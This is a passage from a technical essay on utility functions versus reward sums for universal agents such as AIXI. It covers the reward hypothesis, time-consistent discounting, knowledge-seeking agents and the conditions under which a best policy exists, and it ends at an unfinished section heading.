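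This suggests a general test, which is whether the agent has the same preferences between lotteries over a single percept in every cycle when the rest of the life is held fixed. If it does, then by the uniqueness part of the VNM theorem, the functions $v_k$ differ only by a positive factor and a constant. AIXI's original sum, in which every weight is 1, also requires the factor to be 1, so $u(10)=u(01)$.

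### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which this is true. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the VNM axioms are enough, because each reward can be set to the change in utility. For a reward that depends only on the latest transition (one action and one observation), they add a fifth axiom.

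Their agent has preferences over lotteries of finite histories of every length, including the empty history $\varepsilon$. Write $t\cdot h$ for the history that starts with transition $t$ and continues with $h$. The new axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that each transition has a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries $A$ and $B$,

$$p\,(t\cdot A)+(1-p)\,B\;\sim\;p\,(t\cdot B)+(1-p)\,A,\qquad\text{where } p=\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}.$$

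The axiom mixes the lotteries in this way because a condition on preferences cannot refer to utilities directly. It means that putting $t$ in front of both $A$ and $B$ multiplies the difference between their utilities by $\gamma(t)$. If $\gamma(t)=1$ and two histories are equally likely, the agent does not mind which of them $t$ delays, even if it likes one much more than the other.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences obey all five axioms exactly when there is a utility function with $u(\varepsilon)=0$ and

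$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

One direction of the proof is short. Let $r(t)$ be the utility of the history containing only $t$. Substituting $h$ for $A$ and $\varepsilon$ for $B$ in the axiom, taking expected utilities of both sides, and multiplying by $\gamma(t)+1$ gives $u(t\cdot h)+\gamma(t)u(\varepsilon)=r(t)+\gamma(t)u(h)$. Since $u(\varepsilon)=0$, this simplifies to $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)u(h)$.

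In the light example, let $r$ be 0.6 for light and 0 for dark, and let the discount be 2/3 for both. The recursion gives $u(11)=0.6+\tfrac23\times0.6=1$, $u(10)=0.6$, $u(01)=\tfrac23\times0.6=0.4$ and $u(00)=0$, the values that passed Fishburn's test. If the discount for dark is 1/2 instead, $u(01)$ falls to 0.3 and the other three values stay the same. So the agent that failed Fishburn's test can satisfy all five axioms. Hutter's form can't represent its preferences because the second cycle's weight is 2/3 after light and 1/2 after dark, whereas Hutter sets the weight before the agent has seen anything.

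A designer who sends the rewards can get around this by first multiplying them by the discounts. Bowling and colleagues use this arrangement for the designer's goals, and the designer may also observe more than the agent does. The agent then receives 0.4 for a second light after light and 0.3 for light after dark, and only has to add the rewards. These rewards equal the changes in utility. Over a long life, however, repeated multiplication by 2/3 and 1/2 produces more and more distinct amounts, and any finite set of rewards eventually has too few values to represent them.

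### Ignoring the past when comparing futures

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from a condition that is easier to judge, which is that the agent's preferences are memoryless. The agent moves between the states of a Markov process, and its preferences are memoryless if adding the same past before two lotteries never changes which one it prefers.

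The recursion then follows from the VNM theorem. Since putting $t$ in front leaves every preference intact, the utilities with $t$ and the utilities without it represent the same preferences, and must be related by a positive affine transformation. The constant in this transformation is the reward $r(t)$ and the factor is a multiplier $m(t)$, which gives

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+m(t)\,u(h).$$

The multiplier may be greater than 1, in which case later events count for more after $t$. If we also allow this in temporal γ-indifference and exclude discounts of zero, the two conditions are equivalent.

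Memoryless preferences are much easier to write down than general ones, because they need two numbers for each transition rather than one for each trajectory. They also make planning easier in a Markov environment. As long as every policy has a well-defined value, there is a best policy that depends only on the current state.

A plain sum of rewards requires a multiplier of $m(t)=1$ for every transition $t$. The corresponding axiom, additivity, lets one replace the past in just one branch of a gamble. If that branch has the same probability and past in two lotteries, replacing its past with the same new one in both must not change which lottery is better. To derive $m(t)=1$ from this axiom, consider an even chance of some future $h$ or of nothing further. The agent must be indifferent between putting $t$ before $h$ and putting it before nothing, so $r(t)+m(t)u(h)=r(t)+u(h)$, and the multiplier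 is 1 unless $u(h)$ is zero.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that additivity is somewhat hard to interpret. They could not use the older conditions of Fishburn and others because each transition has to begin in the state where the last one ended. In AIXI, however, any percept can follow any other, so Fishburn's conditions apply to percepts without modification.

Whether preferences are additive also depends on what counts as a single step. A transition in their setting includes the state before it. If the state is the current light level, going from dark to light is a different transition from staying in the light, and the two can have rewards of 0.3 and 0.4. The agent with $u(01)=0.3$ then has additive preferences, although its preferences are not additive when each percept has only one reward.

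Their strongest condition, path-obliviousness, applies when a trajectory's utility depends only on its first and last states. The utility of a trajectory from $s$ to $s'$ is then $\phi(s')-\phi(s)$ for some function $\phi$ of the states. They give chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as examples, and contrast them with gymnastics and figure skating, where the judges score the whole performance. If we treat an agent's entire history as its state, every utility function over histories has this form, with $\phi$ equal to $u$. The rewards are again the changes in utility, and the agent has to remember its entire history.

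### Weights that depend on the cycle

In the recursion, the discount depends on the transition but not on the cycle number, while in Hutter's sum it depends on the cycle number but not on the transition. The two forms overlap only when the weights are geometric, meaning each weight is a constant multiple of the previous one.

To see this, put a transition $t$ in front of a history $h$. Every percept in $h$ moves back by one cycle, so its reward now has the weight $d_{k+1}$ where it previously had $d_k$. The recursion requires the value of $h$ to change by a single factor $\gamma(t)$, whatever $h$ contains. Therefore $d_2/d_1$, $d_3/d_2$ and all later ratios must be equal. AIXI's equal weights satisfy this with a ratio of 1, as long as no history is longer than the agent's lifetime. (If the observations included a clock reading, $\gamma(t)$ could vary with the cycle and would cover other decreasing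 weights as well.)

Suppose the weights for the first three cycles are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and light has a reward of 1. The agent prefers a 60% chance of light in the first cycle, worth 0.6, to certain light in the second, worth 0.5. If a dark cycle is added before both, the 60% chance moves to the second cycle and is worth 0.3, while the certain light moves to the third and is worth 0.33. The preference reverses, so the agent's preferences are not memoryless. They are still coherent, because the agent obeys the VNM axioms over whole histories, with values that depend on the date.

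### Plans that the agent will keep

Such a reversal becomes a problem if the agent makes a plan in one cycle and abandons it in the next. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note that many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they take the $100 immediately instead of waiting another day for the $110.

To study such changes of mind, they allow the agent a new set of weights in each cycle. In cycle $k$ it maximises the expected value of $\sum_{t\ge k}d_t^k\,r_t$, where $d_t^k$ is the weight that it currently gives to a reward in cycle $t$. The weights are time-consistent if, in every environment, the agent later carries out what it planned earlier. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this is the case exactly when, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ with

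$$d_t^k=\alpha_k\,d_t^1\qquad\text{for all }t\ge k.$$

As the agent gets older, it may scale all its remaining weights up or down together, but it must keep their ratios fixed. If the ratio between the weights of two cycles changed, an environment could offer a choice between a reward in the earlier cycle and a reward in the later one, sized so that the agent plans to take one and then takes the other.

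The weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3 are therefore time-consistent if they stay fixed to cycles 1, 2 and 3. They are inconsistent if the agent restarts them every cycle, giving the current cycle a weight of 1. In cycle 1, such an agent would plan to wait for the certain light in cycle 3 (worth 0.33) rather than take a 60% chance of light in cycle 2 (worth 0.3). In cycle 2, the certain light would be worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.6, so the agent would take the gamble. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that, among weights that depend only on how far away a reward is, only geometric weights are consistent.

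Inconsistent weights can leave an agent with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent can stop and collect a reward that grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, or wait one more step. An agent that always looks two steps ahead sees that waiting once gives a larger reward than stopping now. The same is true at every later step, so it never stops. An agent with geometric weights eventually stops. If each weight is 0.9 times the one before, the third step is the best time to stop, and the agent collects 3/4.

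Hutter's 2000 paper allowed both a fixed lifetime and a horizon that moves ahead with the agent. Of the two, only the fixed lifetime is time-consistent, so *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses it. That paper attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly anticipates its later actions.

In practice, the danger may be small. Game-playing programs commonly search to a fixed depth, and Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble. They also prove that almost consistent weights cause only small losses. An agent that knows its weights will change can treat its future selves as other players in a game, but the game may have several solutions. In the environment with the growing reward, the agent that looks two steps ahead has two solutions, one where it stops in the first step and one where it stops in the second.

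An agent that keeps one utility function over whole histories is time-consistent, even if that function doesn't involve rewards. Backward induction finds the best continuation of each branch separately, so the best overall plan is also best after every history with positive probability. When the agent reaches cycle $k$, it has the same utility function and has updated its belief on what it saw, so it ranks the possible continuations as it did when it planned for that history at the start. Hutter's sum with permanent weights is a special case, in which $\alpha_k=1$ for every $k$. The argument doesn't apply to a horizon that moves ahead with the agent, because this amounts to a different utility function in each cycle.

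### Comparing agents by their rewards

Rewards do give learning theory something that an arbitrary utility function does not. They put success in every environment on the same scale. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used this to define a measure of intelligence. Hutter describes the idea behind it as the ability to perform well in a large range of environments. The formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi,$$

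where $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for that environment. AIXI has the highest possible score, which is not surprising, because it maximises nearly the same weighted sum.

Legg and Hutter's measure has no discount weights. They reasoned that an environment can favor early rewards by making later ones smaller. The total reward must then be bounded in every environment, since the sum could otherwise be infinite. Lattimore and Hutter find this elegant, but point out that a discount gives whoever controls the agent a direct way to adjust how short-sighted it is.

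Because the rewards are part of the environments, the measure averages over goals as well as worlds. Suppose that the switch works, and that one environment gives a reward of 1 for each light while another, equally simple, gives 1 for each dark. An agent with a fixed preference for light receives 2 in the first environment and 0 in the second, an average of 1. An agent that learns from reward can press the switch in the first cycle and see whether it is rewarded. It receives 2 where light is rewarded. Where dark is rewarded, it leaves the switch alone in the second cycle and receives 1, so its average is 1.5.

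An advocate of utility functions could object that the agent that prefers light is competent but has a different goal. We could replace $V_\mu^\pi$ with the expected value of that agent's utility function, but that would measure only how well an agent serves that one goal. A general measure of this kind seems to need a range of goals, which the rewards provide in Legg and Hutter's version.

### Learning to predict returns

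AIXI learns to predict percepts and then calculates which action is best. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, introduce an agent called AIQI that predicts its future reward directly, without a model of its environment, as many practical reinforcement learning systems do. They call it the first model-free agent with a proof of near-optimal behaviour in general environments.

AIQI's rewards come from a finite set of numbers between 0 and 1. The quantity that it predicts is the return over the next $H$ steps,

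$$R_{t,H}=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\,r_{t+k},$$

rounded down to a multiple of $1/M$. Where AIXI has a weighted mixture of environments, AIQI has a weighted mixture of rules for predicting this number from the history and the next action. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, and with a small probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

The return for an action becomes known only $H$ steps later, so the agent cannot check its latest predictions immediately. Kim and Lee deal with this by recording a return only every $N$ steps, where $N$ is at least $H$, and using $N$ separate predictors that take turns. By the time a predictor's turn comes again, all the rewards it needs have arrived.

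AIQI's expected return provably stays within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible eventually, with probability one. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the proof shows that it is enough to predict 66 steps ahead, round down to the nearest thousandth, record a return every 104 steps, and act at random once in a thousand steps. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee a margin below 1/4.

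The theorem assumes that AIQI's mixture contains the correct rule for predicting its returns, and this rule depends on how AIQI itself behaves. The theorem also covers only learning from AIQI's own actions. If AIQI learns from another policy's history, it may choose the action that would be best if that policy chose the later actions, which may not be the best action for AIQI.

A utility function that gives no value until the end of a life would be of little use to AIQI, because it would see only one true return per lifetime, after its last decision. AIXI avoids this problem because it can learn about its environment from percepts that carry no value and apply the utility function to the lives it predicts. But AIQI would not strictly need rewards from the environment either. If it could compute the utility of its history so far, it could calculate the change over the last $H$ steps and learn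 to predict that. Kim and Lee's proof would still have to be adapted, since it assumes rewards from a finite set with geometric discounting or, in an extension, faster discounting.

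## Three goals that a reward per percept cannot express

Hutter's sum, which gives each percept a fixed reward and each cycle a fixed weight, cannot express some goals that are easy to state. For example, an agent may want something to happen exactly once, or want to see whatever it least expects.

### Seeing light exactly once

Suppose the agent in the light example wants to see light in exactly one of its two cycles. Its utility function is $u(10)=u(01)=1$ and $u(11)=u(00)=0$. To express this goal with cycle weights $d_1$ and $d_2$, a reward function would have to satisfy four equations:

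$$\begin{aligned}
d_1\,r(1)+d_2\,r(1)&=0 &&\text{for } 11\\
d_1\,r(1)+d_2\,r(0)&=1 &&\text{for } 10\\
d_1\,r(0)+d_2\,r(1)&=1 &&\text{for } 01\\
d_1\,r(0)+d_2\,r(0)&=0 &&\text{for } 00
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the equations for 11 and 00 gives $(d_1+d_2)(r(1)+r(0))=0$. Adding the equations for 10 and 01 gives $(d_1+d_2)(r(1)+r(0))=2$. So no reward function satisfies all four. Rescaling and shifting the utility function $u$ to $au+b$ does not help, because the two sums become $2b$ and $2a+2b$, which are equal only if $a=0$.

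The agent in the previous section with $u(01)=0.3$ also failed this test, but rewards could reproduce its ranking of the four sequences. Here they cannot reproduce even the ranking, because after light the agent prefers dark, which requires $r(0)>r(1)$, and after dark it prefers light, which requires $r(1)>r(0)$. Letting the discount depend on the last percept, as in the Markov reward theorem, does not help, because a discount can shrink the difference between light and dark but cannot reverse it.

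An agent that knows the switch works turns the light on twice if $r(1)>r(0)$ and never turns it on if $r(0)>r(1)$. If the two rewards are equal, the agent is indifferent between all its plans and sees light exactly once only by luck.

The goal is easy to express if each reward is the change in utility, as in the construction by Bowling and colleagues, because the reward can then depend on the history. Let a history have utility 1 if it contains exactly one light and 0 otherwise. The first light then gives a reward of +1, a second light gives −1, and dark always gives 0. The rewards add up to 1 for 10 and 01 and to 0 for 00 and 11, as the goal requires.

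In a longer life, the third light and all later ones bring no reward, since the agent has already failed. Whoever gives the rewards only has to remember whether there have been no lights, one light or more than one. Subramani and colleagues call this kind of arrangement a "reward machine" and include it in their comparison. It consists of a finite set of internal states, with rules for moving between them and a reward function for each move. A reward per percept would also be enough if the designer put the count into the percept itself, so that "light, for the second time" was a different percept from "light, for the first time".

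### Combining aims with different discount rates

Sometimes a reward per percept can express each of an agent's aims but not their combination. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of work and play. Play is worth much less tomorrow than today, while work is worth almost as much, so Pitis gives play a discount factor of 0.5 per step and work a factor of 0.9.

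Suppose that in cycle $t$, counting from $t=0$, percept A (work) is worth $0.9^t$ and percept B (play) is worth $1.5\times0.5^t$. These numbers are slightly simpler than the ones Pitis uses. B is better in the first cycle, by 1.5 to 1. A is better in the second, by 0.9 to 0.75, and stays ahead because B loses value faster. A single reward function with positive weights would need both $r(B)>r(A)$ for the first cycle and $r(A)>r(B)$ for the second.

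Unlike the goal of seeing light exactly once, this goal passes Fishburn's test for additive independence, since its value is the sum of the values of the cycles. A reward per percept still cannot express it, because no single reward function is right for every cycle.

If the agent lives forever, its best plan is to take B once and then A forever, which is worth 1.5 + 9 = 10.5. Taking A from the start is worth 10, and taking B twice and then A forever is worth 10.35. But if the agent recalculates in each cycle as if $t$ were 0 again, it always plans to take B now and start on A in the next cycle, so it takes B forever and collects only 3. Pitis calls this the Procrastinator's Peril.

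Pitis proves that the problem is not special to this example. The proof assumes that each separate aim and the combined preferences obey the VNM axioms. It also assumes that the combination is indifferent between two prospects whenever every separate aim is. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value must then be a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights $w_i$. Finally, today's preferences about tomorrow's actions must agree with tomorrow's preferences, which gives the combination a discount factor $\gamma$ of its own. Comparing the two descriptions of the combined value leads to

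$$w_i\,\gamma_i=w_i\,\gamma\qquad\text{for every aim } i.$$

Every aim with a nonzero weight must therefore have the same discount factor. If the factors differ, no combination that ignores the past can meet all the conditions.

The solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each cycle, the agent multiplies the weight of each aim by that aim's own discount factor. In the example, both weights start at 1, and after one cycle they are 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B. The weights in effect record that the agent has already had its turn at play. This requires storing only one extra number for each aim, rather than the entire history.

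One can also keep a common discount of 0.9 per cycle and put the rest of the change into the rewards. A then always gives a reward of 1, while B gives 1.5 in the first cycle, 0.83 in the second and 0.46 in the third. These rewards depend only on the cycle, so this example requires no memory beyond a clock. If the discount factors depended on the agent's actions, a clock would not be enough.

Pitis has doubts about such consistency over long periods, because it lets an agent's initial preferences govern all its later choices. People's preferences change, and Pitis argues that the current generation "should not be stuck implementing the preferences of our ancestors". One compromise is to let the old weights fade. If they fade slowly enough, the agent in the work-and-play example still plays once and then works. The objection also applies to a version of AIXI whose utility function the designer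 fixes before the first cycle. It applies only partly to Hutter's agent, because its teachers can change what they reward, though they cannot change the weights.

### Valuing improbable histories

Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) proposes an agent that needs no teacher or rewards and whose only goal is to explore its world. The agent places more value on histories that were less probable under its initial belief. If every program in the belief is deterministic, each percept eliminates the programs that predicted something else, so an improbable history has eliminated a great deal.

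Write $\xi(h)$ for the probability that the belief gives to the percepts in history $h$, given the actions in it. There are two common versions of the utility function:

$$u_{\text{square}}(h)=-\xi(h),\qquad u_{\text{Shannon}}(h)=-\log_2\xi(h).$$

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) uses the square version and applies it to the history a fixed number of steps ahead. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the Shannon version, whose expected value is the entropy of the coming percepts. It first rescales ξ so that its probabilities sum to one, because otherwise the agent could mistake missing probability for knowledge. For simplicity, suppose both versions apply to the complete history at the end of a fixed lifetime.

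The two versions rank individual histories in the same order but can rank lotteries over them differently. Suppose one action leads to two equally likely percepts, and another leads to one percept with probability 0.7 and to three others with probability 0.1 each. The expected Shannon utility is 1 bit for the first action and about 1.36 bits for the second. The expected square utility is −0.5 for the first and −0.52 for the second. The Shannon agent therefore takes the second action, and the square agent takes the first.

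The Shannon version looks at first as if it might suit Hutter's sum. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its percepts, each given what came before, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum:

$$-\log_2\xi(h_m)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}-\log_2\xi(e_k\mid h_{k-1}a_k).$$

Each term measures how surprising one percept is, so the utility is a sum of one reward per cycle. But the surprise depends on the history. In the light example, the agent gives probability 2/3 to a working switch and 1/3 to crossed wires. If it presses the switch and sees light, the reward is $-\log_2(2/3)$, or about 0.58 bits. The agent then knows that the switch works, so if it presses again, the reward for the second light is zero. If it had left the switch alone and seen light, the reward for the first light would have been about 1.58 bits. A reward that depends only on the percept cannot take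 all three values, because the percept is the same each time.

The square version doesn't split into separate surprises, but taking differences of utility also gives a reward for each cycle here. That reward is $\xi(h_{k-1})-\xi(h_k)$, the amount of probability that the latest percept removes. Pressing and seeing light removes 1/3, while pressing and seeing dark removes 2/3.

Adding a second lamp that flickers at random whenever the agent looks at it reveals a weakness in both versions. Each look gives one bit of surprise, so looking twice is worth 2 bits, while testing the switch and then looking once is worth only about 1.92 bits. The Shannon agent therefore never tests the switch, although it learns nothing from the second lamp. The square agent makes the same choice.

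Giving the agent more time does not always fix this. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, study a machine whose alarm will either ring once, at a time the agent cannot predict, or never ring. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display, and keeping the display, which shows random colours generated by a rule the agent already knows. The agent thinks the alarm is as likely to ring as not, so the first observation is equally surprising either way, but the display keeps producing surprises afterwards. Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises its discounted surprise always skips the inspection, however patient it is. They prove the same for a square reward of $-\xi(e_k\mid h_{k-1}a_k)$ in each cycle, though this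 differs from the square utility above, which depends on the probability of the whole history.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced surprise with information about which environment is the real one. If $w_\nu$ is the initial weight of environment $\nu$ and $w_\nu(h)$ its weight after history $h$, one can write the new utility as

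$$u(h)=\sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\,\log_2\frac{w_\nu(h)}{w_\nu}.$$

The flickering lamp leaves all the weights unchanged, so it is worth nothing, while testing the switch is worth about 0.92 bits on average. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter show that this agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. This utility still depends on the history, because the same percept may change the weights a lot the first time and not at all the second.

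### What the reward channel can carry

Hutter's environments can depend on the whole history, so a teacher who counts the lights can give AIXI +1 for the first and −1 for the second, and a teacher with a clock can reward work and play at the right rates. Wyeth and Hutter grant that AIXI's universal belief can encode more or less any task.

The knowledge-seeking goals are harder to express through rewards. The universal mixture ξ is uncomputable, so no program could send AIXI rewards that exactly match its surprise. An agent that uses ξ as its belief could calculate its own surprise and would not need to receive it as a reward.

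### Learning a goal and being given it

Even when the rewards express the goal perfectly, an agent that receives them differs from an agent that has the utility function. AIXI has to learn the rule that assigns the rewards, and until it does, it may act on a different one.

Suppose AIXI knows that the switch works. It has pressed the switch once, seen light and received a reward of 1. Two reward rules fit this experience. Under one, every light gives a reward of 1. Under the other, a second light gives a reward of −1. Dark gives 0 under both. If AIXI gives the two rules equal weight, pressing again has an expected reward of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0. Leaving the switch alone also gives 0, so AIXI is indifferent. An agent given the utility function compares $u(11)=0$ with $u(10)=1$ and leaves the switch alone.

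In practice AIXI would probably not be indifferent, because a rule that counts lights seems to need a longer program than one that does not. If the counting program is two bits longer, it has a quarter of the other program's weight. Pressing again then has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so AIXI presses again.

AIXI then receives −1 and discards the wrong rule, but it has already seen two lights and can no longer achieve the goal. If the goal were to see light exactly once a day, it would fail on that day but could do better on all the others. When it can attempt a goal only once, it may learn by trial and error too late to achieve it. AIXI could still learn the rule in other ways, for instance from a written notice next to the switch, if it has found that such notices predict rewards.

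An agent with a fixed utility function has the opposite problem. Suppose the designer made a mistake and the users actually want as much light as possible. AIXI presses the switch a second time, receives another reward and keeps pressing. The other agent leaves the switch alone, and no reward can change its behavior. Hutter originally argued for rewards on these grounds. The argument is good when nobody can reliably write down the goal, but it is weak here because the goal of seeing light exactly once takes one line to write down.

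The two agents choose alike if AIXI's belief contains only environments that pay by the right rule. Let the empty history have a utility of 0. In every such environment, the rewards from cycle $k$ onwards satisfy

$$r_k+\cdots+r_m=u(h_m)-u(h_{k-1}).$$

The last term depends only on the past, so no action can change it. AIXI's formula therefore ranks the available actions exactly as the formula with $u$ does, provided that both agents assign the same probabilities to observations and that these probabilities sum to one. In the example, without the rule that every light gives a reward of 1, AIXI's expected reward for pressing again is −1, so it leaves the switch alone.

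However, to restrict the belief in this way, the designer has to know the reward rule and remove every program that assigns rewards differently. This writes the goal into the agent, which rewards were supposed to make unnecessary. Experience also removes some of these programs, since AIXI discards each one that predicts a wrong reward. But if two rules differ only after a second light, programs with either rule will remain as long as AIXI has not seen a second light.

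### Limited rewards and shrinking weights

This agreement is possible only if the environment can also send the rewards that the rule requires. The goal of seeing light exactly once requires only three rewards, −1, 0 and +1. Leike and Hutter allow only rewards between 0 and 1, but shifting and rescaling the three gives 1 for the first light, 1/2 for dark and 0 for the second light. In a life of two cycles, the total is then 1.5 for exactly one light and 1 otherwise.

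If the agent lives forever, combining work and play requires infinitely many different reward amounts, because the reward for B keeps shrinking relative to the reward for A. But the error from using a finite set is small. With a discount of 0.9 per cycle, the weights add up to 10, so rounding every reward to the nearest hundredth changes the total by at most 0.05, and the best plan stays the same.

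A bigger obstacle arises when the agent discounts rewards but the goal does not fade with time. To make a second light count for −1 in cycle $k$, the environment has to send a reward of $-1/d_k$, which the agent then multiplies by the discount weight $d_k$. With weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, a second light in cycle 50 requires a reward of about −175. For a fixed lifetime, the designer can include such rewards in the finite set.

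If the agent lives forever, no finite set is large enough. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the weights are the same, the cycles after the first fifty can change the total by only about 0.05, yet a second light in cycle 1,000 violates the goal as much as one in cycle 2. Larger rewards only move the problem to later cycles, because the total weight of the remaining cycles goes to zero. A discounted sum of bounded rewards therefore cannot express the goal of seeing light exactly once in an endless life, even if the environment stores the full history.

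## When a best policy exists without rewards

Backward induction starts from the last cycle, so it cannot be used for an agent that lives forever. One can instead compare whole policies. Each policy leads to a probability distribution over infinite histories, which has an expected utility, and the agent can follow the policy whose expected utility is highest. This works only if such a policy exists. There are infinitely many policies, and an infinite set of numbers need not have a largest member (0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on has none).

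### Utility-based AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter define their version of AIXI in this way. Its percepts no longer have to contain rewards. A utility function $u$ gives a non-negative number to every history, including histories that break off because a program in ξ has stopped producing output. The agent then follows the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi,\pi}\big[u(h)\big],$$

where the expectation is over the histories that ξ considers possible when the agent follows $\pi$. The one condition on $u$ is that it must be continuous.

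To see what this means, take an endless history $h$ and let $h_n$ be its first $n$ cycles. Many histories begin with $h_n$, and their utilities have an upper and a lower limit. The function is continuous if, for every $h$, both limits approach the utility of $h$ itself as $n$ grows:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\;\inf_{h'\text{ begins with }h_n}u(h')\;=\;u(h)\;=\;\lim_{n\to\infty}\;\sup_{h'\text{ begins with }h_n}u(h').$$

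For example, suppose a day consists of two cycles and the agent wants to see light exactly once each day. Success is worth 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on. This utility function is continuous. After ten days, everything still to come is worth at most 1/1024, so the two limits are already very close.

A utility function that assigns 1 to seeing light exactly once in an endless life and 0 to any other outcome is not continuous. Even after a million dark cycles, the agent may still see light once or never, so the highest possible utility is still 1 and the lowest is still 0.

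That goal satisfies the VNM continuity axiom, since the agent prefers whichever lottery gives it the higher chance of success. But the agent that refuses any risk of 00 violates the axiom, even though it lives for only two cycles and so has no far future to care about.

### Why continuity is enough

Continuity has a useful consequence when the sets of actions and percepts are finite. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a number of cycles $H$ such that

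$$h_H=h'_H\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;|u(h)-u(h')|\le\varepsilon .$$

In words, nothing that happens after cycle $H$ can change the utility by more than $\varepsilon$, whatever happened before. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) derive this from the Heine–Cantor theorem in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*.

It is also easy to prove directly. Suppose for some $\varepsilon$, no $H$ works. Then there are arbitrarily long beginnings after which the utility can still vary by more than $\varepsilon$. Since there are only finitely many first cycles, infinitely many of these beginnings share the same one. Infinitely many of those share the same second cycle, and so on. The shared cycles form an infinite history. After any beginning of this history, the utility can still vary by more than $\varepsilon$, which contradicts continuity.

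It follows that a continuous utility function is bounded. There are finitely many beginnings of $H$ cycles, and after each of them the utility varies by at most $\varepsilon$. (With infinitely many percepts this would be false. If the first percept could be any whole number, a utility equal to that number would be continuous and have no upper limit.)

The same kind of argument shows that a best policy exists. Let $V^*$ be the least upper bound of the expected utilities of all policies, and take a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach it. In the light example, there are only 2 ways to behave in the first cycle, 8 in the first two and 128 in the first three. Infinitely many policies in the sequence must therefore agree on the first action. Infinitely many of those must also agree on how to respond in the second cycle, and so on. Together, these shared choices define a policy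 $\pi$. Over any finite number of cycles, $\pi$ behaves exactly like policies in the sequence whose expected utilities are arbitrarily close to $V^*$.

Now choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and its $H$. A policy that behaves like $\pi$ for $H$ cycles gives the same probabilities as $\pi$ to everything that can happen in those cycles, and what happens later changes the utility by at most $\varepsilon$. The expected utility of $\pi$ is therefore at least $V^*-\varepsilon$. Since this is true for every $\varepsilon$, the expected utility of $\pi$ equals $V^*$.

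Mathematicians call the first half of this argument compactness. Lattimore and Hutter used it together with continuity to prove that best policies exist for discounted rewards, and Wyeth and Hutter cite that proof rather than writing out a new one. In his post about the work, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes it as an early conference paper without complete proofs. The gap seems harmless for this result because the missing steps are standard.

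### Always better to wait

Wyeth and Hutter give an example of what can happen without continuity. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1. If it first takes action 1 in cycle $t$, it receives $1-1/t$ in that cycle and nothing in any other. There is no discounting.

Acting in the second cycle is worth 0.5, in the tenth 0.9, and in the hundredth 0.99. Waiting one more cycle is always better, but an agent that waits forever receives nothing. The least upper bound is 1, and no policy reaches it.

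The existence proof fails because the utility function is discontinuous at the history in which the agent always waits. After any number of zeros, the agent can still obtain a utility of 0 or almost 1. The policies "wait until cycle 10", "wait until cycle 100", "wait until cycle 1,000" and so on have expected utilities approaching 1. They match "wait forever" for more and more cycles, but that policy is worth 0.

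The goal of seeing exactly one light in an endless life leads to the same difficulty. Suppose a switch works at most once and gives light with probability $1-1/t$ if the agent first presses it in cycle $t$. If the first press fails, the switch is broken for good. The chance of success then equals the payment in Wyeth and Hutter's example, and again no policy is best. Unlike a discounted sum of bounded rewards, a utility function can express this goal, but utility-based AIXI excludes it.

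When no policy is best, an agent could settle for one within 0.01 of the least upper bound, such as acting in cycle 100. Such a policy exists for any bounded utility function. However, the agent has to stick to its choice. If in cycle 100 it looks again for a policy within 0.01 of the bound, it may pick "act in cycle 200", and it could keep postponing forever without ever choosing a policy that looked bad at the time.

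The example also reveals a problem with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem as they stated it in 2011. They allow discount weights with an infinite sum if the expected reward still to come approaches zero under every policy. Wyeth and Hutter's example meets this condition, because any policy either acts at some point and then has nothing left to collect, or never acts and never collects anything, yet the example has no best policy. The proof seems to require that the remaining reward shrink at a common rate for all policies. Bounded rewards and weights with a finite sum guarantee this.

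Continuity is sufficient for a best policy but not necessary. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it never sees dark and 0 otherwise. This utility function is discontinuous because a single dark cycle, even after a million light ones, changes the utility from 1 to 0. But a best policy always exists. The probability of having avoided dark can only fall over time, so a policy that matches nearly optimal policies for any number of cycles cannot do worse than they do over an infinite run. The other examples had no best policy because the agent could postpone success forever.

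### Long-run average reward

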